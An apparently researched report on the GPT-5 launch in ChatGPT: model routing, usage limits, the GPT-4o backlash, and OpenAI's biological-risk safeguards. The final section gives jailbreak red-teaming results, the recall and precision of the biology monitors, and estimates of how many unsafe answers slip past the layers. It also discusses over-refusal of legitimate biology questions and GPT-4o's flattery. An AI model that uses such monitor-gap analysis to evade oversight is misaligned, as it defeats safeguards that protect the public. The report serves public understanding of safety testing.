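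Free users got no such increase. *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (Çelebi, 2025) reproduced posts of 10 August in which Altman promised higher reasoning limits to Plus subscribers, rather than to all users as the title suggests. Altman also wrote that OpenAI had to make "capacity tradeoffs" between ChatGPT and the API, existing and new users, and research and products. Two days later, according to BGR, he said OpenAI would first make sure that paying ChatGPT users got more total usage than before GPT-5, then prioritize existing API customers, and then improve the free version of ChatGPT.

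Free users were still limited to 10 messages every five hours and one Thinking message a day when BGR's *Here's How Often You Can Use Google Gemini's Free Plan Each Day* later compared ChatGPT with Gemini. OpenAI has since dropped these limits. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that text messages on the Free plan became unlimited in the week of 10 August 2026, a year after the launch, and that thinking mode has no separate limit unless the user also has it process files or use other tools.

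### Fallback models

Free and Plus users who ran out of GPT-5 messages could keep chatting with a smaller fallback model. For example, if a student on the Free plan sent ten messages about physics problems between 7:00 and 7:30 p.m., any further messages went to GPT-5 mini until the five-hour limit reset, probably for the rest of the evening.

The student might still get some reasoning. According to OpenAI's announcement, the fallback included the small reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, but the support document, as BGR summarised it, mentions only "GPT-5 mini". If the router still worked after the limit, the fallback was not always a step down, since gpt-5-thinking-mini had performed better than the full-size fast model on difficult health questions.

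At launch, Plus subscribers could manually select GPT-5 Thinking for up to 200 messages a week. After reaching that limit, they could not select it again that week, and there was no smaller reasoning model to replace it. OpenAI added GPT-5 Thinking mini as a fallback on 12 August. In both cases, the router could still choose the full reasoning model after a subscriber reached the limit, so the subscriber could try asking for reasoning in a message.

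Most free users probably did not reach their limit on most days. According to Chatterji and colleagues, 700 million users sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, which is about 26 per user per week, or fewer than four a day. But people send messages in bursts, and some send far more than others. A long conversation could easily pass ten messages in an evening, and people tend to have long conversations when they do homework, fix code or work through a personal problem. The limit therefore most affected the free users who were most likely to have a use for reasoning.

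GPT-5 may also have reduced how often free users could use a full-size model. Android Authority estimated that they could typically send GPT-4o 25 to 50 messages every three hours. PYMNTS described the old limit as unspecified, so the estimate is rough. If it is about right, the Free plan's allowance for full-size models fell from at least eight messages an hour to two. Plus subscribers kept their GPT-4o limit of 80 messages every three hours until OpenAI doubled it.

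### Limits on reasoning inside the limits

The Free plan included only one GPT-5 Thinking message a day. That was too little for anyone who wanted regular help with hard questions, so nearly all the reasoning that free users received had to come through the router.

OpenAI's rule that automatic switches did not count toward Thinking limits seems to have applied to free users too. There is some doubt because BGR described the exemption as covering weekly limits, and the free Thinking limit was daily. But *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a later version of OpenAI's help page, exempts automatic switching from manual Thinking limits in general. A free user could then, in principle, have received ten answers with reasoning in five hours if the router had classified all ten messages as hard. But OpenAI set the threshold for switching, so it could reduce free users' reasoning without changing any published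 limit.

Free and Plus users had the same models, but Plus subscribers had much more control over which one answered. If the router chose the fast model, a Plus subscriber could select GPT-5 Thinking and ask again, up to 200 times a week, a limit later raised to 3,000. A free user could reword the question, use the day's one Thinking message or accept the answer.

Message counts also omit how long the model reasons about each message. On 17 September, OpenAI let paying users choose a thinking time for GPT-5 Thinking. Plus and Business (formerly Team) users could pick Standard or Extended. Pro users could also pick Light, the quickest setting, or Heavy, the deepest. Extended had been the default for Plus, but OpenAI made the shorter Standard setting the new default for everyone. Plus subscribers who kept the default therefore got less reasoning per message than in August, under the same limit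 of 3,000 messages. OpenAI said it made the change because some users had found the answers slow. That is plausible, but the change would also have saved computing power.

OpenAI ran all the models at high reasoning effort to get the scores it advertised for GPT-5. In a note to the announcement, it described this setting as "the upper bound of what a user might experience" in ChatGPT. Someone who asked a question on the Free plan would usually have gotten an answer from the fast model instead.

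### Altman's figures of 10 August

Three days after the launch, Altman published the only figures OpenAI has given for how many people used reasoning. The share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Among Plus users, who were already paying for access to reasoning models before GPT-5, it had risen from 7% to 24%. Willison thought the most revealing part was how few people had ever used the old model picker to upgrade from GPT-4o.

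The share of people using reasoning rose at least sevenfold on the free plan and more than threefold on Plus. But these increases are based on percentages Altman posted on X, and he didn't explain how they were measured or give dates for the "before" figures.

The cause of the increase is unclear. The Decoder later wrote that Altman had credited the router, but he did not mention it in his post. The router is still the most likely explanation for free users, since hardly any of them had used the old reasoning button and GPT-5 gave them little new reason to choose reasoning manually. The cause is much harder to identify for Plus subscribers. Their menu had shrunk from a list of confusingly named models to two options, one with "Thinking" in its name. Many subscribers were also trying out a heavily publicised new model, and some may have selected GPT-5 Thinking because they had read that the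 router was broken.

The percentages also count people rather than messages, so a person who received one reasoned answer counts the same as a person who received fifty. Suppose 1,000 free users each send six messages in a day, which is a reasonable number. If the 70 who used reasoning did so once each, the reasoning model answered 70 of 6,000 messages, or 1.2%. If it answered everything those 70 people sent, the share was 7%, and it could be higher if they sent more messages than everyone else. The true figure was probably nearer the low end of this range, because the router chooses a model for each message and will usually classify only some of a person's questions as hard.

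The figures also don't show whether the increase lasted. Altman posted them while the rollout was still unfinished and two days after OpenAI had announced changes to the router's threshold. The share was likely to rise if he had counted free users who did not yet have GPT-5, and to fall if much of the increase came from curiosity. Altman expected use of reasoning "to greatly increase over time", but OpenAI has not published a later figure. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down ChatGPT use up to September 2026 by topic, region, age and whether a message is for work, but not by reasoning model. The figure for free users could not have continued in the same way after 11 December, when OpenAI stopped automatically routing them to reasoning.

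### From percentages to people

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. If all of them had been free users who opened ChatGPT every day, 7% would have been 49 million people. The real number for the Free plan on any day must have been lower.

- Altman's percentages appear to be shares of the people who use ChatGPT on a given day, and there are fewer of those than weekly users. If 60% of weekly users came on a typical day, the 49 million would fall to about 29 million. If 40% did, it would fall to about 20 million.
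- The 700 million includes subscribers, whom Altman counted separately.
- It also includes signed-out visitors, who did not yet have GPT-5.
- Some people count more than once. Chatterji and colleagues note that a person with two accounts appears as two users, as does a signed-out visitor who uses two devices in the same week or clears the browser's cookies.

This does not include Plus subscribers. OpenAI did not publish their number alongside the percentages, but for every 10 million active on a given day, 2.4 million would use reasoning, up from 700,000 before GPT-5.

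An estimated 20 to 30 million free users a day used reasoning after GPT-5's release, compared with at most 3 or 4 million before it by the same method. That would be a remarkable number for a technology OpenAI had first previewed eleven months earlier, but it is far fewer than hundreds of millions of people using reasoning at once.

The share of free users who got a reasoned answer over a longer period could be much higher than 7%, because it may not have been the same people every day. If every free user had a 7% chance of getting one on each day of use, about 30% of those who used ChatGPT five days a week would get at least one in a week. If the same people asked hard questions every day, the weekly figure would stay close to 7%. The actual figure must be between these, since some people ask harder questions than others but nearly everyone asks a hard one occasionally. By December, a large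 share of regular free users may have received at least one answer from the reasoning model, perhaps without noticing.

### What people were asking

Chatterji and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether most ChatGPT messages needed reasoning, though they did not compare reasoning models with fast ones. They used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million messages by topic, and no researcher read the messages. The sample covers adult, signed-in users on the Free, Plus and Pro plans who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their conversations. It ends in June 2025, just before GPT-5 arrived.

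Three topics accounted for about 77% of messages: practical guidance, such as how-to advice and tutoring (roughly 29%), writing (about 24%) and seeking information (about 24%). The areas in which OpenAI had most clearly shown the benefits of reasoning made up less than 8% of messages over the whole period, with computer programming at 4.2%, mathematical calculation at 3% and data analysis at 0.4%. Technical help as a whole fell from 12% to around 5% of ChatGPT use in a year, possibly because programmers were moving to specialised coding tools.

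Work also made up a declining share of messages. In June 2025 people sent about 2.6 billion messages a day on these plans, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, and 73% of them were unrelated to work. A router that sent most of this traffic to the fast model would often have been right, because requests like writing a birthday message or finding a substitute for buttermilk don't need a minute of reasoning.

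But topic is only a rough guide to difficulty. Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of messages, and a wrong answer to a student's chemistry problem does some harm. Health questions fall under practical guidance, alongside fitness and beauty tips, yet the reasoning model had done far better than the fast one on difficult health conversations. An ordinary question about whether two medicines are safe together could benefit more from reasoning than a request to write a short program. The topic figures explain why a router would choose reasoning for only a minority of messages, but they don't show whether OpenAI's router chose the right ones.

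Nearly everyone got a new fast model. gpt-5-main automatically replaced GPT-4o for signed-in users during August and for signed-out visitors in October. Most of this use was outside the United States, which accounted for about 13% of messages according to figures OpenAI (2025) gave two weeks before the launch. Reasoning reached far more people than before, but most users still did not use it on any given day. Message limits cannot fully explain this. Plus subscribers could get reasoning whenever the router chose it and could select it themselves for another 200 messages a week, yet on Altman's figures, 76% of those using ChatGPT on a given day did not use reasoning.

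## What went wrong in launch week and what OpenAI reversed

Altman posted those percentages during what Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. People were angry about poor answers and the loss of the old menu and GPT-4o, and many blamed the router for all of it. OpenAI reversed several of its decisions within eight days.

### From 7 to 15 August 2025

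On Thursday 7 August, OpenAI began removing older models from consumer accounts as each account received GPT-5. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes release notes that listed eight of these models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. Old chats reopened with the nearest replacement, so those begun with GPT-4o continued in GPT-5 and those begun with o3 in GPT-5 Thinking. Pro subscribers could still select GPT-4o, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI keeps GPT-4o active and doubles GPT-5 usage for some users*, but Plus subscribers and free users could not.

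OpenAI gave more warning of other removals. In April 2025 it announced the removal of GPT-4 from ChatGPT 20 days ahead, and the release notes that introduced GPT-5 gave users of Standard Voice, an older way of talking to ChatGPT aloud, 30 days' notice. Developers also get advance notice when OpenAI retires a model from the API, as Edwards (2025) pointed out in *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess*. ChatGPT users got no such notice for the models retired at GPT-5's launch. During the launch broadcast, OpenAI had GPT-4o and GPT-5 each write a joke eulogy for those models, according to posts by Altman that Mowshowitz collected in *GPT-5s Are Alive*.

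The router failed on the same day. TechRadar's *We hear you* reported that Altman told Reddit users on 8 August "we had a sev", engineers' term for a serious incident. He said the autoswitcher, his name for the router, had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He did not give the hours of the outage or say which model had answered in the meantime. It was probably the fast one for most messages, which would explain why GPT-5 seemed less capable than it was.

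Around noon Pacific time on 8 August, about a day after the launch, Altman promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, but did not say for how long. On X he announced the change to the router's threshold and higher usage limits. According to Willison's copy of the post, he also promised to show which model had answered and to make reasoning easier to select manually.

OpenAI continued the rollout as complaints came in, and by 9 August GPT-5 had reached all Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025). The company also moved GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro into the main model menu.

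On Tuesday 12 August OpenAI added three settings for GPT-5. Auto let the router choose the model, Fast selected the fast model and Thinking selected the reasoning model. GPT-4o returned to the menu on all paid plans, but not on the Free plan, and subscribers could switch on a longer list that included o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again.

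Three days later OpenAI made GPT-5's default personality warmer, because users had found it too reserved and professional. The change added small acknowledgements, such as "Good question" or a brief mention of the user's circumstances. OpenAI reported no increase in sycophancy on its internal tests, which mattered because it had withdrawn a flattering version of GPT-4o in April.

### Which complaints the router caused

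Press reports often conflated separate complaints. Goldman, for instance, described people mourning lost companions and developers finding that performance had dropped, then wrote that many blamed the router. The router cannot have caused the drop for developers using the API, because the API does not route messages.

Poor routing was not limited to the outage. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who had early access to GPT-5, described a small test in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He asked for an SVG drawing of an otter using a laptop on a plane. In SVG, the model has to describe the image's shapes in text without seeing the result. In about two thirds of his attempts, GPT-5 treated the request as easy and instantly produced a poor picture. In the rest, it thought for six or seven seconds and drew a much better one. Mollick ran the test before the launch, so the outage cannot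 explain why the same prompt went to different models. Repairing the outage would not have changed that, although moving the threshold might have.

Some failures blamed on the router are harder to attribute to it. Mowshowitz reproduced an exchange in which a user complained that GPT-5 was terrible even when set to Thinking, and an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the switcher was broken. But selecting Thinking should have bypassed the router. Either the fault also affected manual choices, or Roon was blaming the router for the reasoning model's own mistakes.

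Users also complained that they had lost control over the model and could not tell which one had answered. In a 9 August post quoted by Willison (2025), Mollick wrote that unless people paid and knew to select GPT-5 Thinking or Pro, they sometimes got the best available AI and sometimes one of the worst, possibly within a single conversation. The router caused this switching, but it did not require OpenAI to hide the model's name or remove the old menu. After 12 August, ChatGPT had a router, a label and a menu.

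Casey Newton of Platformer thought the label showing which model had answered was valuable in its own right. In *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he argued that AI companies should offer users control, or transparency where they can't offer control, because the company has an incentive to choose the cheapest model. Someone who sees the fast model handle a complicated question well may also stop asking for reasoning when it isn't needed. But the label appears only after the answer, and a user would still have to run the question again to find out whether the other model would have done better.

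The third complaint came from users' attachment to GPT-4o and had very little to do with the router. These users would have missed GPT-4o's manner even if the router had sent every message to the right GPT-5 model. At most, the router made matters slightly worse by changing the tone mid-conversation.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, dated 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed a personal bond with GPT-4o, such as friendship or companionship, about 13% described depending on it for work, and about 6% did both. More than half of the posts fitted none of the study's categories. One user who depended on GPT-4o for work called it a partner in a creative business and said its removal without notice had been a huge blow.

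Attachment was more common in *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025), which examined 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, mostly from X. It appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, a difference Naito attributes to culture. Both studies searched for people already talking about GPT-4o, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, so neither can show how common attachment was among ChatGPT's users. Altman called it "a very small percentage" without giving a number, though one in a thousand ChatGPT users would be 700,000 people.

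The complaints about attachment and control also reinforced each other. Lai found that posts describing the change as a removal of choice were more likely to use the language of rights, and reads this as one reason private grief turned into collective protest. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. The data show only an association, but the explanation is plausible because users who could have kept GPT-4o would have had little to protest, however much they disliked GPT-5.

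William Falcon, chief executive of the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were upset because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than earlier models. Mowshowitz considered it a large advance on GPT-4, but one that had arrived in stages. Subscribers who used o3 already had much of the improvement by August.

### What OpenAI's leaders conceded

Altman wrote that suddenly removing models that people's workflows depended on "was a mistake". He went further on 14 August at a dinner with ten reporters, where he said "we totally screwed up some things on the rollout", according to Fortune (2025), citing The Verge. Newton's version, from handwritten notes taken in a noisy restaurant, has "definitely" instead of "totally". Newton also reported that OpenAI had assumed nearly everyone would be happy with a better model.

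Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, gave the fullest explanation in *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*. He told Heath that failing to keep GPT-4o available for a while had been "a miss". When Heath asked why OpenAI had not staged the change, Turley said it "definitely wasn't a cost thing". The aim was simplicity, he said, because ordinary users found it overwhelming to choose a model for each question. OpenAI had kept the old models on the Pro plan because it expected experienced users to be there, but it had not realised how many were on cheaper plans.

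Turley's denial about cost is hard to accept entirely. He also said that serving old models costs money, and Altman limited GPT-4.5 to Pro subscribers because it needed so many chips. Still, simplicity had been OpenAI's stated goal since the February roadmap and may well have been the main reason.

In the longer interview, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, Heath asked why OpenAI would restore GPT-4o when ChatGPT's usage had risen since the launch. Turley said usage data might not reflect how experienced users felt, and that OpenAI wanted to build for them as well as for the average person. He compared ChatGPT to macOS, which is simple for most people but lets experts change almost anything. He also promised that OpenAI would give users notice before any future retirement of GPT-4o, as it already did for developers and enterprise customers.

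### Who gained from automatic choice

Mollick criticised the router but thought it would help most people. Many had used only GPT-4o and, in his view, had never seen what AI could do with a hard problem. Mollick (2025) noted in *Mass Intelligence* that even paying customers had rarely selected o3. A menu was therefore a poor way to get them the better model.

Mowshowitz judged Auto "a poor product unless you are on the free tier". He thought the fast model was not much better than GPT-4o apart from its personality and reduced flattery, but that GPT-5 Thinking was a substantial improvement on o3. A subscriber who wanted good answers therefore still had to choose the model every time. Willison objected to the unpredictability, because the choice of model can change an answer dramatically and people who rely on ChatGPT for skilled work want to know what they will get.

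These judgements are compatible because they compare the router with different alternatives. Someone who never opened the menu would otherwise have got a fast model every time, so even a router that missed most hard questions would be an improvement. Experienced subscribers were comparing the router with their own choice of model, which could reflect information the router did not have, such as how much an error would matter. Mollick himself recommended selecting Thinking by hand.

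According to Mowshowitz, the technology analyst Ben Thompson wanted OpenAI to keep the interface as simple as possible and select the model silently, even if that made ChatGPT worse for the few expert users. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* remarked that complexity can only be shifted and that users have to deal with it when the router fails. The August menu was a reasonable compromise because Auto remained the default and people could ignore the other two settings without losing anything.

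### What happens when everyone changes together

Even a rollout of two or three days gave some protection, because the router's failure could affect only accounts that already had GPT-5. On launch day, Altman said that 20% of paid users had it. A few days later, the same fault would have reached nearly every signed-in user who let the router choose, all at the same time. But OpenAI did not use this protection fully, because it finished the rollout before restoring GPT-4o to the menu or adding the new settings.

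A slower release would also have provided a comparison group. Suppose OpenAI had first given GPT-5 to 1% of users, who rated 75% of its answers as good, while a similar group still using the old models rated 80% as good. With 2,000 ratings from each group, chance would typically move the difference by about 1.3 percentage points, so a five-point gap would be a clear warning. These figures are invented, but they show that a small trial could detect a fault as large as a broken router without exposing the other 99% of users to it.

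Once every user has been switched to a new system, the company can compare it only with the past, and too much else changes at the same time. Turley reported that usage rose after the launch, but a heavily publicised release brings in curious users, so usage could rise even if many existing users liked the product less. OpenAI had also changed the fast model, the reasoning model, the menu, the limits and the default manner together, so a complaint that "GPT-5 is worse" could concern any of them. Researchers outside the company had even less information. Naito limited his study to 48 hours because OpenAI was changing the live system without publishing version numbers, and a longer study would have mixed reactions to different systems.

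One advantage of changing everything at once was that OpenAI could not overlook the response. Thousands of people lost GPT-4o within days of one another, found each other under one hashtag and made the same demand. If OpenAI had removed the model from a few accounts each week, the same people might have complained separately to a help desk. A gradual removal is gentler on users, but it can weaken their bargaining power.

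Advance notice would probably have helped more than speed in removing the old models or restoring them. Anthropic announced the retirement of three Claude 3 models in May 2025 and shut them off two months later. Newton recounts that about 200 people held a mock funeral in a San Francisco warehouse. They were clearly attached to the models, but they had had time to prepare. Anthropic's audience was much smaller, so the comparison is only suggestive. Newton recommended at least several months' notice unless a model poses a risk of catastrophic harm, and Naito proposed staged rollouts with a short period in which the old and new models are both available.

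### Whether this was iterative deployment working

Within about a day, OpenAI corrected the router and agreed to restore GPT-4o, and it had a new menu ready by the fifth day after launch. Few companies with hundreds of millions of users reverse themselves so quickly. Launch week therefore looks at first like a success for OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment. Turley made the general case for that policy when he told Heath that an AI company learns a great deal about its models only after launch.

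The faults OpenAI repaired were unusually easy to find and undo. Anyone could see that GPT-4o was gone, and OpenAI only had to restore a menu option to bring it back, because it still ran the model for developers and Pro subscribers. If the router wrongly sends a hard medical question to the fast model, the user may never complain, and if they act on the answer, changing the threshold later won't undo the result. The quick response to the backlash is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would find a less obvious fault, or find it in time.

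OpenAI could also have foreseen much of the trouble. It already gave developers notice before retiring models, and Altman wrote after the launch that the company had been tracking users' attachment to AI for about a year. Removing GPT-4o from millions of accounts does seem to have shown OpenAI how many people would object and how strongly. In September, it postponed the retirement of Standard Voice after users asked to keep it, which suggests that the lesson had some effect.

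Giving users what they demand can also conflict with protecting them. Days before the launch, in a post that Willison quoted, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The backlash then led it to restore that model to the people most attached to it. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison reported, said that ChatGPT should be more careful with people who lean on it for life advice, but that taking that support away without warning could also hurt them. Naito concludes more broadly that once many users are attached to a model, even a change made for safety harms the company.

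OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced the date on 29 January, only 15 days ahead, although Altman had promised "plenty" of notice. This was also less notice than the company had given for GPT-4. It explained that it had improved the personality of later models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that is a share of all users, it understates demand, because people on the Free plan could not choose GPT-4o after August. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using it in their custom GPTs until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page.

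## What safety testing and safeguards came with the mass release

OpenAI's most serious safety concern about GPT-5 was that someone might use its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, to help make a biological weapon. Such misuse would be hard to spot because the person would try to hide it. OpenAI put gpt-5-thinking under stricter rules than o3, while offering it on a free plan that almost anyone could join.

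### The High capability decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. The rules cover only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice (anyone with basic relevant training) meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

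OpenAI had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could do this. The system card placed the model "on the cusp" of the threshold and said OpenAI was applying the High safeguards mainly to prepare the organisation for more capable updates. OpenAI's own test results fit that description. When asked to correct errors in common laboratory protocols, every model it tested scored below 42%, the median for scientists with PhDs. On a harder set based on unpublished protocols, gpt-5-thinking beat o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, by one percentage point.

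The decision was still reasonable, because giving some students and biologists vaguer answers than they needed was a much smaller harm than the enormous, irreversible one that could result if OpenAI was not cautious enough.

OpenAI had made the same choice in July for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. Its system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, argues that recent gains in capability each looked minor but that several together could carry a model over the threshold. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) had warned that a High rating could mean delaying a release or limiting who could use the model. OpenAI instead put gpt-5-thinking on every ChatGPT plan, so it had to rely on safeguards other than a restricted release.

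Under the framework, OpenAI can argue that a High model is safe to release because users can't get dangerous help from it, because monitoring would catch them before they did serious harm, or because the people with access are trustworthy. Its examples of ways to support the trust argument include identity checks and "iterated deployment to wider user groups", a form of staged access. A company can't vouch for everyone on a free plan, so the case for GPT-5 depended on robust refusals and good monitoring. "We basically need, like, near perfection," OpenAI's safety head said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), adding that human reviewers had to quickly catch whatever the automated systems missed.

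The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI published a summary of the report behind that judgement but withheld details that could help attackers. Withholding them is sensible, but it means outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

### Training the model to limit its answers

OpenAI had trained earlier models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer it fully or refuse. This works badly for dual-use questions, which can have harmless or harmful purposes. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person could be preparing for the Fourth of July or building explosives.

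Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) showed how fragile the old method was in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked o3 for the same technical details about fireworks in two different wordings. It fully answered one and refused the other, which only sounded more suspicious.

The new method, safe-completion training, concentrates on what the answer contains. OpenAI first shows the model examples in which it reasons about the safety policy and then does one of three things: answers directly, gives only general information, or declines and suggests an alternative. Reinforcement learning follows. One grader scores each answer for helpfulness, *h*, and another scores it for safety, *s*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

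*r* = *h* × *s*

The scores below are invented, for a dual-use question that the model may answer only in general terms.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions that clearly break the policy | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A general overview with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

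Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. A bare refusal also scores low, so training favors the most useful answer that the policy permits. Under the revised policy, an answer is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harm. Stated intent still counts, so if someone announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anybody else.

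Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. On dual-use prompts, gpt-5-thinking's rate of safe answers was nine percentage points higher than o3's, and on malicious prompts it was ten points higher. The researchers also hired people to compare the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. These reviewers rated 90% of gpt-5-thinking's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found gpt-5-thinking more helpful 56% of the time and o3 32%.

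GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides its safety training, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety-training method. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the safe-completion model was more helpful than the refusal model but no safer. In the same test, gpt-5-thinking was considerably safer than o3, and its failures were milder, with 14.7% of its unsafe answers carrying moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Much of gpt-5-thinking's safety gain in biology therefore probably came from the stronger model or its other training. The clearest benefit of safe-completions in biology was that legitimate users got more help without a loss of safety.

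A method that judges one answer at a time could miss a user who collects harmless-looking pieces of information over many conversations. OpenAI considers this risk low and cites an experiment on ChatGPT agent. Contractors with scientific training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about producing dangerous biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. With ChatGPT agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one topic and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other.

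That is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one, which the experiment lacked the statistical power to detect. OpenAI also assumes in its threat model that an attacker would need to ask questions persistently for weeks or months, which a one-hour quiz can't reproduce.

### Two monitors

In addition to training, OpenAI added two automated monitors that check user messages, the model's use of outside tools and its final answers. The first, a fast topic classifier, picks out anything related to biology and passes it to the second, a reasoning model. The second monitor compares the answer with OpenAI's categories of dangerous information and determines whether the user may see it.

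Recall is the share of relevant cases such a monitor catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Monitor | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Any biology content | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor, on deliberately hard cases | Help with weapons or risky dual-use work | 0.838 | 0.647 |

Out of 1,000 biology conversations, the topic classifier would catch 960. It would also flag about 340 conversations on other subjects, but this does little harm because a flag only triggers the second check. OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content.

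The reasoning monitor's mistakes matter more. Out of 1,000 dangerous answers like those in its test, it would miss 162. It would also wrongly flag about 460 acceptable answers, so a student or researcher might lose a legitimate reply. But OpenAI built this test from borderline cases and from attacks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, so recall on ordinary dangerous requests is probably higher. Precision could be higher in daily use because ordinary biology questions are easier to classify than borderline ones. It could also be lower, because dangerous answers are much rarer than in the test and even a few false flags could outnumber the correct ones.

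The layers together stop more unsafe answers than any one of them does alone. On prompts written by experts with biosafety-related PhDs, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking gave an acceptable answer 92.1% of the time before any monitor intervened, up from 82.9% for o3. That leaves 79 unsafe answers per 1,000 prompts. If the two monitors caught 96% and 83.8% of what reached them, about 15 of the 79 would get through. This estimate optimistically assumes that the layers fail independently, but a skilled attacker looks for a prompt that defeats all of them.

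OpenAI reused both monitors from ChatGPT agent and did not test them separately again for GPT-5, so the figures above are the ones for ChatGPT agent. The monitors still worked the same way, but the free plan brought in a much larger and more varied public.

### Which messages the monitors covered

OpenAI says the monitors covered all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it says nothing similar about gpt-5-main. The router's choice of model for each message therefore also determined which safeguards OpenAI had promised to apply.

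The fast model, gpt-5-main, may still have had some monitoring. In June, OpenAI described biology monitors on every product that used its frontier models, but didn't say which models counted as frontier. The framework requires these safeguards only for High models, so leaving gpt-5-main out would also be consistent with it. But the split between fast and reasoning models doesn't cleanly separate safe from dangerous knowledge. GPT-4o, which gpt-5-main replaced, had already scored above the average human baseline on a test of virology troubleshooting.

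### Bans and vetted access

Automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, also looked for accounts that repeatedly sought dangerous information. OpenAI could ban these users and, in extreme cases, notify the police. While preparing ChatGPT agent, it had tested this process by sending two days of testers' conversations to the enforcement team without special treatment. The system queued every active tester for review, and staff banned them all.

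Bans suit the threat OpenAI describes, because someone who must keep asking for weeks gives reviewers many chances to notice. They are a weaker deterrent on a free plan, where a banned user loses no money and can try to open another account. OpenAI says it has measures against this but has published no results for them. Developers could face stricter checks, because OpenAI reserved the right to require payment or identity details before letting them use gpt-5-thinking through the API.

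The restrictions on gpt-5-thinking's biology answers also affect researchers with good reasons to ask detailed questions. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI was still building a trusted access programme for vetted institutional customers in the life sciences and biodefence. Approved users would get a version that answered dual-use questions in detail but still refused to help with weapons. OpenAI later extended the idea to GPT-Rosalind, which it offers to government and allied teams with approved public-health or biodefence missions, according to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

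In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called OpenAI's general approach commendable when it was used in ChatGPT agent, but said the real test would be how well the protections worked in practice. Refusing dangerous requests without blocking safe ones has remained difficult. In 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a later OpenAI model correctly answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refused more than 90%.

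### The testing before and after launch

More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours, or about 12 hours each, looking for weaknesses in GPT-5. According to the system card, the total includes testing related to violent attack planning, malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and biology. OpenAI's later post *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) seems to attribute all 5,000 hours to the biological safeguards, but the system card is more detailed.

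In one exercise, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to plan violent attacks with gpt-5-thinking and o3, without knowing which model they were using. They judged gpt-5-thinking the safer model 65% of the time. In a similar comparison on biological weapons, testers judged it safer 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about seven points. Microsoft's testers, who combined manual testing with nearly a million automated conversations, also considered it safer than o3 on the most dangerous topics and on prohibited content. They were less satisfied with how it responded to some people in distress.

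The largest biology exercise took place on a platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Participants made 28,367 attempts to get prohibited information out of gpt-5-thinking and submitted 277 successful reports, just under 1% of attempts. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the reasoning monitor would have stopped 58 and that the other two were grading errors. The system blocked participants once every four messages on average.

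A 1% success rate would not be reassuring by itself, because someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But at the rate seen in the exercise, that person would also trigger about 25 blocks, which should give the enforcement team ample reason to review the account.

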